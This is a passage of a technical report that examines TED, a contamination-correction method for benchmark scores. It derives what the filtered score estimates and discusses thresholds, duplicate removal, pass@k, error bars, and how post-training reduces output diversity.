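A value of τ that suits one benchmark may be far too low for another. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compared TED with their own method. They kept τ = 2 for HumanEval but searched for a better value for GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. They found that 50 suited both of their models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. GSM8K solutions are only about 100 tokens long, so a sample had to differ from the greedy answer by about half its length to be kept. The filter therefore removed broadly similar answers as well as near-copies. Dong and colleagues had used τ = 2 throughout, including for models contaminated with GSM8K.

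Researchers who contaminate a model themselves can search for the τ that brings the adjusted score closest to the clean one. An evaluator testing a model whose training history is unknown has no clean score, so they must fix τ in advance, probably by borrowing a value from experiments that deliberately contaminated models on the same benchmark. Making τ proportional to answer length, as CDD does, would at least avoid treating short and long answers differently, though someone would still have to choose the proportion.

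### Choices the formulas leave open

Anyone who implements TED has to settle several further details, and some of them can change the score more than τ does.

If every sample is within τ edits of the greedy answer, nothing survives and pass@1 becomes 0/0. This can easily happen on strongly memorised questions. If each sample has probability p of being a near-copy, the chance that all 50 are near-copies is p⁵⁰. That is 0.5% for p = 0.9, 36% for p = 0.98 and 61% for p = 0.99. The evaluator has at least four options, none of them neutral:

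- Count the question as 0, which assumes that the model could not have solved it without memorising it.
- Drop the question, which means that different models end up with different versions of the benchmark.
- Use the unfiltered accuracy, which puts the inflation back where recitation is strongest.
- Keep sampling until something survives. At p = 0.99 this takes 100 draws on average, and such a rare answer may well be a slip rather than a fair sample of the model's ability.

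The results in *LNE-Blocking* suggest that Hou and colleagues scored such questions as 0. Their most heavily contaminated Llama 3.1 models got 99.5% of their GSM8K samples right, but the TED score was 5%. Using the unfiltered accuracy for these questions would have kept the score high, and dropping them could have produced 5% only if nearly all the remaining answers were wrong.

In the same comparison, Hou and colleagues define TED by the near-greedy filter alone and leave out duplicate removal, so their figures come from a slightly different method than the original. In the ten-sample example above, one method gives 0.50 and the other 0.33.

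Evaluators must also decide whether to clean up the texts before comparing them. With τ fixed at 2, the ten answers to problem 122 score 0.67 without any clean-up. Stripping comments turns the answer with the comment into an exact copy of the greedy answer, which leaves three correct answers out of five and lowers the score to 0.60. Giving variables standard names as well puts every correct answer within two edits of the greedy answer, so all of them are removed and the score is 0 out of 2. A thorough clean-up removes more recited answers, but also more answers that the model did not memorise, because short correct programs often differ only in comments and variable names.

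Extra text after the solution has the opposite effect. A model may finish the requested function and then write a second function or example calls. Unless the evaluator removes this text, it can make every sample unique and many edits away from the greedy answer, even if the solution itself is a copy. Edit counts also depend on the tokeniser. A long variable name may be one token for one model and three for another, so the same τ is not equally strict for both. For a closed model, the evaluator may have to use another model's tokeniser.

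The formulas treat two samples as duplicates only if their texts match. Comparing program behaviour or final answers to maths problems would catch reworded copies, but it would also treat correct solutions as duplicates of each other, because correct programs for the same task normally give the same outputs and correct maths solutions end in the same number. Duplicate removal would then leave at most one correct answer per question, while wrong answers could survive in several versions. A model with 40 correct samples and 10 different wrong ones would score 1/11 from duplicate removal alone. Applying the near-greedy filter to final answers would be even worse, because it would discard every correct sample whenever the greedy answer was correct.

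Multiple-choice questions have the same problem if the model replies with a single letter. Any two one-token answers are at most one edit apart, so τ = 2 discards every answer. With τ = 0, the near-greedy filter removes the greedy letter, and duplicate removal keeps one copy of each other letter that the model sampled. A question then scores 0 if the greedy letter is correct, and between 1/3 and 1 if the greedy letter is wrong and the correct letter is among the samples.

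Chai and colleagues nevertheless applied TED to MMLU and TruthfulQA, and some of the filtered scores were above 0.9. If they compared bare letters with τ = 2, such scores are possible only if questions with no answers left after filtering keep their unfiltered accuracy. Alternatively, they may have compared longer answers. The rules would be workable if the model were asked to explain its choice and the filter compared the full responses, with only the final letter marked, but this would no longer be the original MMLU task.

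Sampling temperature also affects the outcome. Dong and colleagues sampled at 0.8, while Hou and colleagues used 0.7 in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. The lower temperature should leave somewhat fewer of the same model's answers after filtering. TED scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same temperature, threshold and clean-up, and handled questions with no remaining answers in the same way.

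### What it costs

Fifty samples and a greedy answer make 51 generations per question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Generations for TED |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 8,364 |
| GSM8K (test set) | 1,319 | 67,269 |
| MMLU | 15,908 | 811,308 |

This is practical for short programs. For a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per answer, running TED on GSM8K would take about 336 million tokens. Dong and colleagues suggest generating the samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of text. If an evaluator already draws 50 samples to estimate pass@1, TED adds only the greedy answer.

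Comparing the texts takes little computation. The usual method for computing an edit distance fills in a table with one cell for each pair of tokens, which comes to 10,000 cells for two answers of 100 tokens and 25 million for two of 5,000. TED depends only on whether the distance exceeds τ, so a program can skip every cell more than τ steps from the table's diagonal. With τ = 2, this leaves about 25,000 cells for the 5,000-token answers.

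Drawing fewer samples would save money but make the score noisier, because filtering reduces the number further. If a model solves a question half the time, its accuracy over 50 independent samples has a standard error of about 0.07. If only 5 samples remain after filtering, the standard error is about 0.22. Averaging over many questions reduces much of this noise, but the questions with the fewest remaining samples are usually those where the model recited most. Dong and colleagues report that TED works better with more samples. Hou and colleagues argue in *LNE-Blocking* that even 50 samples leave too few non-memorised answers to score heavily contaminated models reliably.

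## What the filtered score measures

Drawing more samples makes a filtered score less noisy, but this helps only if the score converges to the clean score. Dong and colleagues justify their two rules by intuition and test them by experiment, but they give no formula for what the filtered score estimates. The derivation below is original to this report and starts from the simplest account of memorisation in which TED could work.

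### Recited answers mixed with ordinary ones

Suppose the contaminated model recites one memorised answer to a question with probability m, and otherwise answers as the clean model would, with accuracy A. If the memorised answer is correct, the leak raises the probability of a correct answer from A to m + (1 − m)A. For example, if A = 0.6 and m = 0.5, it rises to 0.8.

Suppose also that the greedy answer is the memorised text. (This must be so once m exceeds one half, because every token of the memorised text then has a probability above one half when its turn comes.) The near-greedy filter removes all the recitations. It also removes any ordinary answers that happen to fall within τ edits of the memorised text. Let q be the probability that a clean answer falls there, and a the accuracy of the answers that do. A share (1 − m)(1 − q) of all samples survives the filter, and a share (1 − m)(A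 − qa) survives and is correct. Dividing the second share by the first gives

filtered accuracy = (A − qa) / (1 − q).

The unknown m has cancelled, which is the great attraction of the method. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the model recites 60% or 90% of the time. But the result differs from A by

q(A − a) / (1 − q),

which is zero only if q = 0 or a = A. For a question with A = 0.6, the filtered accuracy is:

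| q | All nearby answers correct (a = 1) | All nearby answers wrong (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The middle column shows the usual kind of leak, because benchmarks mostly leak with correct solutions. The filter removes some correct answers that the clean model would have found, so the score is too low.

The size of q depends on the type of question. Hardly any clean answer of several hundred tokens will be within two edits of a given text, so q is close to 0 and the formula returns A. For one-line programs, q is larger because there are few sensible ways to write them.

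With m = 0, the same formula describes a model that was not trained on the question. In that case q is the probability of generating an answer close to the model's own greedy answer, which is probably higher than the probability of generating one close to a leaked text written by someone else. The filter can therefore distort an uncontaminated model's scores more than a contaminated model's, and the average may not show it. Suppose an uncontaminated model has A = 0.6 on one question, where its greedy answer is right, and A = 0.4 on another, where it is wrong. If q = 0.3 on both, and the nearby answers are right and wrong respectively, the filtered scores are 0.43 and 0.57. The average is still 0.5, but the harder question now has the higher score.

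### Where the cancellation breaks down

The formula assumes that at least one answer survives. With m = 0.98 and q = 0.3, a sample survives with probability 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, so the chance that none of 50 survives is 0.986⁵⁰, or 49%. The table continues the example with A = 0.6 and a = 1. The last column counts a question with no survivors as 0.

| m | Unfiltered accuracy | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance of no survivors | Expected filtered score |
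|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 17.5 | 0% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 3.5 | 3% | 0.42 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 49% | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 70% | 0.13 |

So the amount of memorisation matters again where the inflation is worst. Dropping the questions with no surviving answers would keep the expected score at 0.43 for each remaining question, but the benchmark would then consist mainly of the questions the model memorised least. At m = 0.98, a question with at least one surviving answer has only 1.4 on average, so its score is nearly always 0 or 1.

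Another assumption is that the filter catches every recitation. Suppose that one recitation in ten differs from the greedy answer by more than τ edits, as CodeLlama's did when it renamed a variable. With A = 0.6, the filtered accuracy is then 0.64 at m = 0.5, 0.79 at m = 0.9 and 0.93 at m = 0.98, even if q = 0. The more a model has memorised, the larger the share of recitations among the answers that remain. Raising τ catches more of them, but it also raises q, which may be why no single τ suits every benchmark.

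Light memorisation causes a different problem, because the near-greedy filter can remove ordinary answers and keep the recitations. If m is 0.3 and the clean model starts 80% of its answers with one token that differs from the first token of the memorised text, that token has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the greedy answer starts with it and the filter removes ordinary answers that resemble it. Duplicate removal still reduces the recitations to a single copy, which is a good reason to have a second rule.

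### Training that changes every answer

A more basic objection is that training on a leaked question also changes the model's other answers. On HumanEval's problem 122, CodeLlama's answers were mostly wrong before the leak. After the leak, most of the answers left after filtering were correct, and even the two wrong ones were one-line sums in the style of the leaked solution. If the mixture were right, these answers would have looked like the ones from before the leak.

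In that case the answers the model doesn't recite have a different accuracy, A′, and the near-greedy filter estimates (A′ − q′a′)/(1 − q′), where q′ and a′ describe the changed distribution. No choice of τ turns A′ into A. A′ will be higher than A if the model has learned how to solve the question, and it could be lower if the extra training has damaged the model, as seems to have happened with CodeLlama on MBPP.

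A measurement in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* tests the mixture directly. Hou and colleagues fed the clean model's greedy answer, token by token, into a contaminated Llama 2 and looked for places in the first ten steps where the two models preferred different next tokens. If the mixture were right, the models could disagree only while the text so far still matched the memorised answer, since after any departure from it the contaminated model would behave exactly like the clean one. Where they disagreed, the clean model's choice would always be the contaminated model's second choice, because the leak would have raised one token's probability and left the order of the others alone. In the experiment, it was the second choice only about half of the time. The leak had evidently reordered the other options as well, which is consistent with TED removing only a small share of the inflation from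 this model.

That model had trained on the leaked questions for five epochs, and a mixture might describe a text memorised once in pretraining rather better.

### What duplicate removal estimates

Ordinary accuracy weights each text by its probability. If a model writes one correct program half the time, that program contributes 0.5 to the accuracy. Duplicate removal gives every distinct text the same weight, however often the model writes it.

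Take a model with no leak that has one correct text with probability 0.5 and ten wrong texts with probability 0.05 each. Its accuracy is 0.5. The first row of the table gives the expected score after duplicate removal alone, and the second row gives it with right and wrong swapped:

| Samples drawn | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct text, ten wrong | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
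| One wrong text, ten correct | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

As the number of samples grows, the score approaches the share of distinct texts that are correct, here 1/11 or 10/11. More samples take the score further from 0.5 in this example, so Dong and colleagues' remark that more samples work better cannot hold in general for this rule. An evaluator who draws 10 samples is also measuring a different quantity from one who draws 50. For a real language model the limit isn't meaningful, because almost any text has some tiny probability, including endless wrong programs and endless correct ones with different comments. The rule distorts the score little when answers are long, because nearly all of them are distinct anyway.

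Statisticians call this problem sampling without replacement. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, note that rejecting duplicates is one way to draw such a sample, and that estimating an average from it requires weights to correct for the changed probabilities. Each text's weight is its probability divided by its chance of being in the sample. With 10 draws, the correct text above has a weight of 0.5/0.999 ≈ 0.50 and each wrong text has a weight of 0.05/0.401 ≈ 0.125. A typical sample contains four of the wrong texts, so the weighted score is 0.50/(0.50 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, which is the correct value. The technique dates back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and is still used, for example in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026), but TED omits the weights.

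Weighting the answers by their probabilities would not fix the method, because the only probabilities available come from the contaminated model. The weighted score would accurately estimate that model's inflated accuracy. The right weights are the clean model's probabilities, but anyone who had the clean model could test it directly.

Combining the rules also makes the score depend on m, but in a different way. Suppose the clean model is the one with a single correct text and ten wrong ones, and the near-greedy filter removes only the recitations of a separate memorised text. Heavier memorisation leaves fewer answers after this filter, so duplicate removal distorts the score less. The clean accuracy is 0.5 throughout, but the expected score from 50 samples rises from 0.13 at m = 0.5 to 0.23 at m = 0.8 and 0.35 at m = 0.9.

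### pass@k, majority votes and error bars

Chen and colleagues prove that their pass@k formula is unbiased by assuming that the number of correct samples follows a binomial distribution, which requires independent draws with a fixed chance of success. Under the mixture, the near-greedy filter alone preserves these conditions, because the surviving answers are independent draws from what is left of the clean distribution. The formula then estimates pass@k for that remainder, provided that at least k answers survive. If fewer do, evaluators can compute 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed share p of correct answers, but Chen and colleagues show that this consistently underestimates pass@k.

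Removing duplicates violates the assumption completely. For the model with one correct text at probability 0.5, the true pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. After duplicates are removed, 50 samples typically leave the correct text and nine wrong ones, and the formula gives 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.50.

The pass@k formula produces a plausible number even when it is given the wrong inputs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations of coding agents that count the unit tests of a single attempt as if they were separate attempts. Passing 4 tests out of 10 then gives a pass@5 of 0.976, while passing 2 out of 5 gives 1.000, although both are 40% of the tests. On simulated agents, this misuse produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct calculation gave 0.00 to 0.12.

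Majority voting, also called self-consistency, fares worse because it returns the model's most frequent final answer, and TED removes the frequencies it depends on. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) describes a case with 12 wrong responses in which the vote has an expected accuracy of 20.5% if the 12 agree and 97.8% if they all differ, with the same number of correct responses. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows, so its accuracy on a single question goes to 0 or 1.

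Filtering can change which answer wins a vote among the samples. In the example of the honest model with A = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the nearby answers are right. If the wrong answers all give the same number, the correct number wins a vote among 50 unfiltered samples about nine times in ten. The near-greedy filter removes half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so the correct number then wins only about one time in five. Duplicate removal would distort the vote further by counting any solution that the model repeats word for word only once.

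Error bars on a filtered score need more care than usual. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) sets out the standard approach, which treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and computes the standard error from the spread of the mean scores for each question. Averaging K independent answers to a question reduces the random part of its score's variance from σ² to σ²/K.

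After filtering, the number of answers left, K, differs from question to question, and after duplicate removal those answers are not independent. An evaluator therefore cannot use σ²/K to calculate how many samples are enough. Pooling all the remaining answers across the benchmark does not solve this. Miller warns against pooling even without a filter, because answers to the same question are related. Pooling filtered answers would also give the most weight to the least memorised questions.

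The spread between question means still gives a usable standard error, as long as the evaluator fixes the rule for empty questions in advance. But this standard error measures uncertainty about the filtered score, not its distance from the clean score. If the question scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval is about ±0.06 on HumanEval's 164 questions and ±0.02 on GSM8K's 1,319. Neither interval would cover an error of 0.17, which the formula gives for A = 0.6, q = 0.3 and a = 1, and a larger benchmark would narrow the interval without reducing that error.

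### Which claim a filtered score supports

Researchers who study measurement call this a problem of construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. When a model repeats memorised answers, the metric no longer measures reasoning. Bean and colleagues use "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning" as an example of how to define a phenomenon by what it excludes. TED keeps the task but changes the metric, so the new metric needs its own justification.

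Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate the broad concept that people want to measure from its precise definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. They criticise machine learning researchers for tending to jump from the broad concept straight to an instrument. TED is arguably an example. The broad concept is ability without memorisation, and the natural precise definition is the clean score. The instrument measures the accuracy of the distinct answers a model gives when it departs from its greedy answer. This quantity is well defined, but it equals the clean score only under the conditions derived above.

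According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that inferring capabilities from benchmark results usually takes several steps and that each step needs its own evidence. A filtered score adds a step, because the evaluator must infer the clean score from it before inferring the model's ability from the clean score. Evidence that GSM8K is a good test of arithmetic reasoning supports only the second of these inferences.

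Even a perfect filter would recover the accuracy of answers sampled at temperature 0.8, while published scores often come from greedy answers, and the two can differ without any leak. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. The model averages 67% when it samples at temperature 1 and 75% when it always picks the likelier answer. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2. A filtered score should therefore be compared with the unfiltered accuracy of the same samples, not with a greedy leaderboard score.

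A sharp drop in accuracy after filtering shows only that the model's correct answers were concentrated near its greedy answer or among repeated texts. Memorisation would explain this, but so would confidence in an answer the model had worked out.

A stronger claim is that the near-greedy filter, used alone, gives a lower limit for the clean score. The formula implies this when the memorised answer and its close variants are correct, because a is then at least as large as A and the error cannot be positive. A cautious evaluator could use this limit, but it depends on the mixture. If the leak has also improved the other answers, the filtered score can be higher than the clean one.

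Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. Filtered scores can reliably show this only if their errors are similar for both models. Suppose neither model has seen the test. The first has an accuracy of 0.8, and 60% of its answers are near a correct greedy answer, while the second has an accuracy of 0.6 and only 10% of its answers are near one. The near-greedy filter removes these answers, so the first model scores (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.50 and the weaker second model scores higher, at (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.56.

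## Confident answers that were not memorised

In that example, the stronger model loses its lead because it keeps giving the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues doubt that an uncontaminated model would do this. They argue that a language model can choose among many tokens with similar meanings, so its output distribution "ought to not exhibit peakedness" unless the model has memorised something. To support this, they calculate a 0.6% chance of repeating 100 tokens, assuming an average token probability of 0.95.

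### The calculation for a more confident model

Small changes to the assumed 0.95 have a large effect on the chance that a sample reproduces a given text word for word, as the table shows.

| Average token probability | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

At 0.99, more than a third of a clean model's samples would be exact copies of a 100-token greedy answer.

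Even at a probability of 0.95 per token, the argument is weaker than it looks. A set of 50 samples would contain at least one exact copy of the greedy text 26% of the time, and one copy is enough for CDD's default rule to flag the question. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 also favours the most likely token. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and one other token has the rest, the model draws the more likely one 97.5% of the time, and the chance of repeating 100 such tokens rises to 8%. TED also discards answers one or two edits away from the greedy text. If every departure from that text changed only one token, 12% of samples at 0.95 would fall within two edits. The true share is probably lower, because one changed word often leads to others.

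How confident are real models? Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor,

BF = exp(average entropy per token),

where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were tossing a coin. A typical answer of N tokens has a probability of roughly BF⁻ᴺ, so 1/BF plays the part of the 0.95 in the original calculation.

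On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, with written-out reasoning and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.35 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, 1.31 for its instruction-tuned version and 1.23 for a reasoning model of the same size. Even a branching factor of 1.23 corresponds to a token probability of only 0.81. At that probability, a typical 100-token text would recur about once in a billion samples. So Dong and colleagues seem to be right about long answers, and a model that has not memorised the test should rarely come within two edits of its greedy answer when it writes out its working.

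Shorter answers are more likely to recur. At the same confidence per token, a ten-token answer would recur 13% of the time. The greedy answer is also more probable than a typical sample, and an average over many questions does not show which ones the model is nearly certain about.

### Easy questions and conventional answers

Some questions have one obvious answer. Most Python programmers who need the mean of a list `xs` would write `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, and so would most language models, whether or not they had trained on the question. If a model writes this line every time, TED has no samples left to score.

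Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) provide some evidence that easy questions make answers more alike. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. For 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. After the first stage of post-training, the reasoning version got 92% of GSM8K questions right and kept 36% of the base model's diversity. On MATH's geometry problems, it got 50% right and kept 54% of the diversity.

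Part of the reason is that wrong answers differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues separated the diversity lost when errors disappear from the diversity lost among correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, compared with 38% on MBPP and 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks. Most of the diversity lost on HumanEval therefore came from wrong answers disappearing. For example, the uncontaminated CodeLlama gave ten different answers to problem 122, and nine were wrong. A model that learns to program properly will stop producing such answers, so its samples will look more alike even if it has never seen the test.

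### What post-training does to variety

Before releasing a model, developers usually post-train it in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning often comes last. Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of Olmo 3 through this process. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

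| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both fully trained versions lost about two thirds of their diversity. Think lost most of it during training on answers from just two other models, which probably explains why that first drop was so large. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the diversity.

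Leaked questions could in principle explain some of this. HumanEval, the MATH problems and three other tasks shared 7% to 30% of their material with the post-training data, measured by runs of 13 identical tokens. The other nine tasks, including GSM8K, shared 2% or less but showed the same pattern. This comparison is not conclusive, because counting identical runs misses reworded questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues found many of those in the same model's training data. Tasks with no answer to memorise give better evidence. In story writing, the effective number of different stories among the 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama models prompts made of random characters, the base models' branching factor was about ten times that of the post-trained models.

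But TED compares wording, and most of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured was in meaning. The variety of word sequences stayed level or rose, because the post-trained models expressed the same content in different words. Such answers would pass the near-greedy filter. Code may behave differently. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, summarises a 2025 study of code generation by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models varied less in both wording and syntax. On HumanEval, extra samples also helped Think less than Instruct, probably because Think was repeating the same solutions. With sixteen attempts instead of one, the share of problems solved rose from 87.7% to 95.7% for Think and from 81.2% to 98.2% for Instruct.

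Reinforcement learning makes little difference to average diversity in the table above, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a growing body of research in which training on problems with checkable answers drives entropy down to a very low level. Both findings can be true because they use different measures. Entropy concerns the choice of the next token, while Karouzos and colleagues compared the meanings of finished answers after removing the written reasoning. They also found that the last stage of training made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, which an edit-distance filter would pick up. The effect of reinforcement learning on diversity also varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

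*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports one run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the chance of repeating a typical 100-token text rose from about 7 in a billion to 1 in 1,100. For a 20-token text, it rose from 2% to 25%. This is a single run, and the fall is described as a failure to fix, so it may overstate what happens in a well-managed run. But it shows how training can make short answers repetitive while long ones stay varied.

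Two explanations of the fall in entropy suggest that it need not involve memorising particular questions. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to continued training on tokens the model has already mastered. When tokens with a probability above 0.99 were excluded from training, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested. Tomihari (2026) argues theoretically, in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, that because a model's internal representations vary little from one input to another, each update can systematically raise the model's confidence. If so, a model could become more confident about questions it never practised.

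A model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Revisiting Entropy* links severe loss of entropy to poor calibration, where the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. On TruthfulQA, Olmo 3 scored lower with the most common of 16 answers than with its greedy answer, because its answers converged on the misconceptions that the questions tend to elicit. In cases like this, the near-greedy filter would remove mostly wrong answers and raise the score.

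### The ChatGPT study

Dong and colleagues applied both of their methods to two 2023 versions of ChatGPT, 0613 and 1106. The models are long out of date, but the study shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret peakedness when they don't know what a model was trained on.

The researchers used HumanEval and two comparison sets. HumanEval_R is a rewritten HumanEval with new function signatures, instructions translated into German, French and Chinese, and different example tests in the prompt. The hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct stayed the same. CodeForces2305 contains 90 problems from the easiest level of a programming contest site, all published from May 2023 onwards, after ChatGPT's training data ended. For this study, the researchers made CDD stricter, so that it flagged a question only if more than 20% of the sampled answers were exact copies of the greedy answer.

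| Questions | Version | pass@1 | TED score | Average peakedness | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0613 | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.131 | 24% |
| HumanEval | 1106 | 0.725 | 0.596 | 0.233 | 41% |
| HumanEval_R | 0613 | 0.430 | 0.401 | 0.046 | 10% |
| HumanEval_R | 1106 | 0.468 | 0.417 | 0.059 | 11% |
| CodeForces2305 | 0613 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.005 | 0% |
| CodeForces2305 | 1106 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0% |

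Dong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had probably trained on HumanEval and that the problem was getting worse. The comparison sets rule out the simplest alternative, that ChatGPT repeats itself on every programming question. HumanEval_R, which has the same underlying tasks as HumanEval, also shows that the tasks alone are not enough to produce the repetition.

But rewriting the questions made them harder to follow as well as less familiar. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 18 points for the older version and 26 for the newer one. A model that had memorised the English text would do worse on a Chinese translation with a new signature, but so would a model that understood English instructions better than Chinese ones. In both cases, its confidence would fall and its answers would vary more.

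The contest problems are a poor comparison for a similar reason. ChatGPT solved them in only 6% to 8% of attempts, and a model that is nearly always wrong has no obvious solution to repeat. Contest programs also have to read their input and print the result, so they are probably longer than most HumanEval answers, which leaves more room for variation. A fairer comparison would use new problems with short solutions that ChatGPT solves 60% to 70% of the time. If it had repeated itself much less on those than on HumanEval, memorisation would have been the natural explanation.

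The change between the two versions is more informative. Peakedness rose by 77% on HumanEval but by only about 30% on each of the two comparison sets. Additional post-training might explain a general rise of about 30%, but the further rise on HumanEval would have to come from something specific to that benchmark. The contest figures are based on only about 20 to 30 exact copies among 4,500 samples, so the agreement between the two comparison sets may be partly chance. TED also reduces the newer version's lead on HumanEval from 11 points to 4, about the same as its unfiltered lead on HumanEval_R. Both findings are consistent with the newer version having memorised more of HumanEval.

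The drop in the TED score adds little to this evidence, because discarding exact copies of a correct greedy answer would lower the score by the same amount whether the model recited those answers or worked them out. If 13% of the samples for every question were such copies, discarding them would lower a pass@1 of 0.613 to 0.555, almost exactly the TED score of the older version.

TED took 3 points off the older version's score on the rewritten questions in HumanEval_R and 5 points off the newer one's. If those questions are clean, TED penalised the model for answers it had not memorised. If they are contaminated too, as Dong and colleagues suggest when they describe TED as effective on them, they cannot be used to show how a clean model behaves. Some memorisation of HumanEval is quite likely because the benchmark had been public since 2021, but the study does not show how much of the 6-point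 and 13-point drops it accounts for.

### Being right every time

Many users want a model to give the same right answer whenever they ask. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark to measure this, with 544 questions in families of four close variants. The questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new starting questions for the families and kept only those that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

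Kelly and colleagues use both pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and passᵏ, which requires all k to succeed. If a model solves a question with probability p and its attempts are independent, passᵏ is pᵏ. A model that is right 97% of the time is right four times in a row only 89% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time manages it 96% of the time. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When these five had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

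TED would penalise the most reliable models most on questions like these. The answer to the mug question is 4, and such short replies cause the same problem as single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. A model that replies "4" fifty times is perfectly reliable, but the near-greedy filter leaves it without a score. Even with τ = 0, a model that replies "4" 45 times and "5" five times would score 0, although 90% of its answers were correct.

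TED is not needed for new questions and was never meant for one-word answers, but a developer cannot make a model consistent only on new benchmarks. If training makes the model give the same short, correct program every time it attempts an easy task, its TED score on HumanEval will fall even though it has memorised no more of the benchmark than before.

The conflict is much smaller for long answers, because Kelly and colleagues check whether the answer is right, while TED compares the text. A model that reaches the right result every time but explains it in fifty different ways gets full marks on both measures. The families of variants also separate ability from recitation, regardless of wording, because a model that had memorised the answer to one question would tend to repeat it on a variant where it is wrong.

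### Whether the loss stays small for stronger models

The main defence of TED is that it hardly affected uncontaminated models in the original tests. Before the leak, for example, TED lowered CodeLlama's HumanEval score from 0.219 to 0.209, and Dong and colleagues call the effect "small and almost negligible". Later experiments support the assumption behind this. In Sela's small models, peakedness on unseen questions stayed at about 0. Hou and colleagues report in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that a contaminated Llama 2 repeated its greedy answer on leaked questions but gave many different solutions when sampled on other questions.

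These models were all weak on the tests, though. CodeLlama solved HumanEval problems on 22% of its attempts, and the clean version of Llama 2 did about as well on GSM8K. Much of the variety in a weak model's samples comes from wrong answers, and too few of the samples are correct and close to the greedy answer for their removal to change accuracy much. This also explains why ChatGPT lost almost no accuracy on the contest problems.

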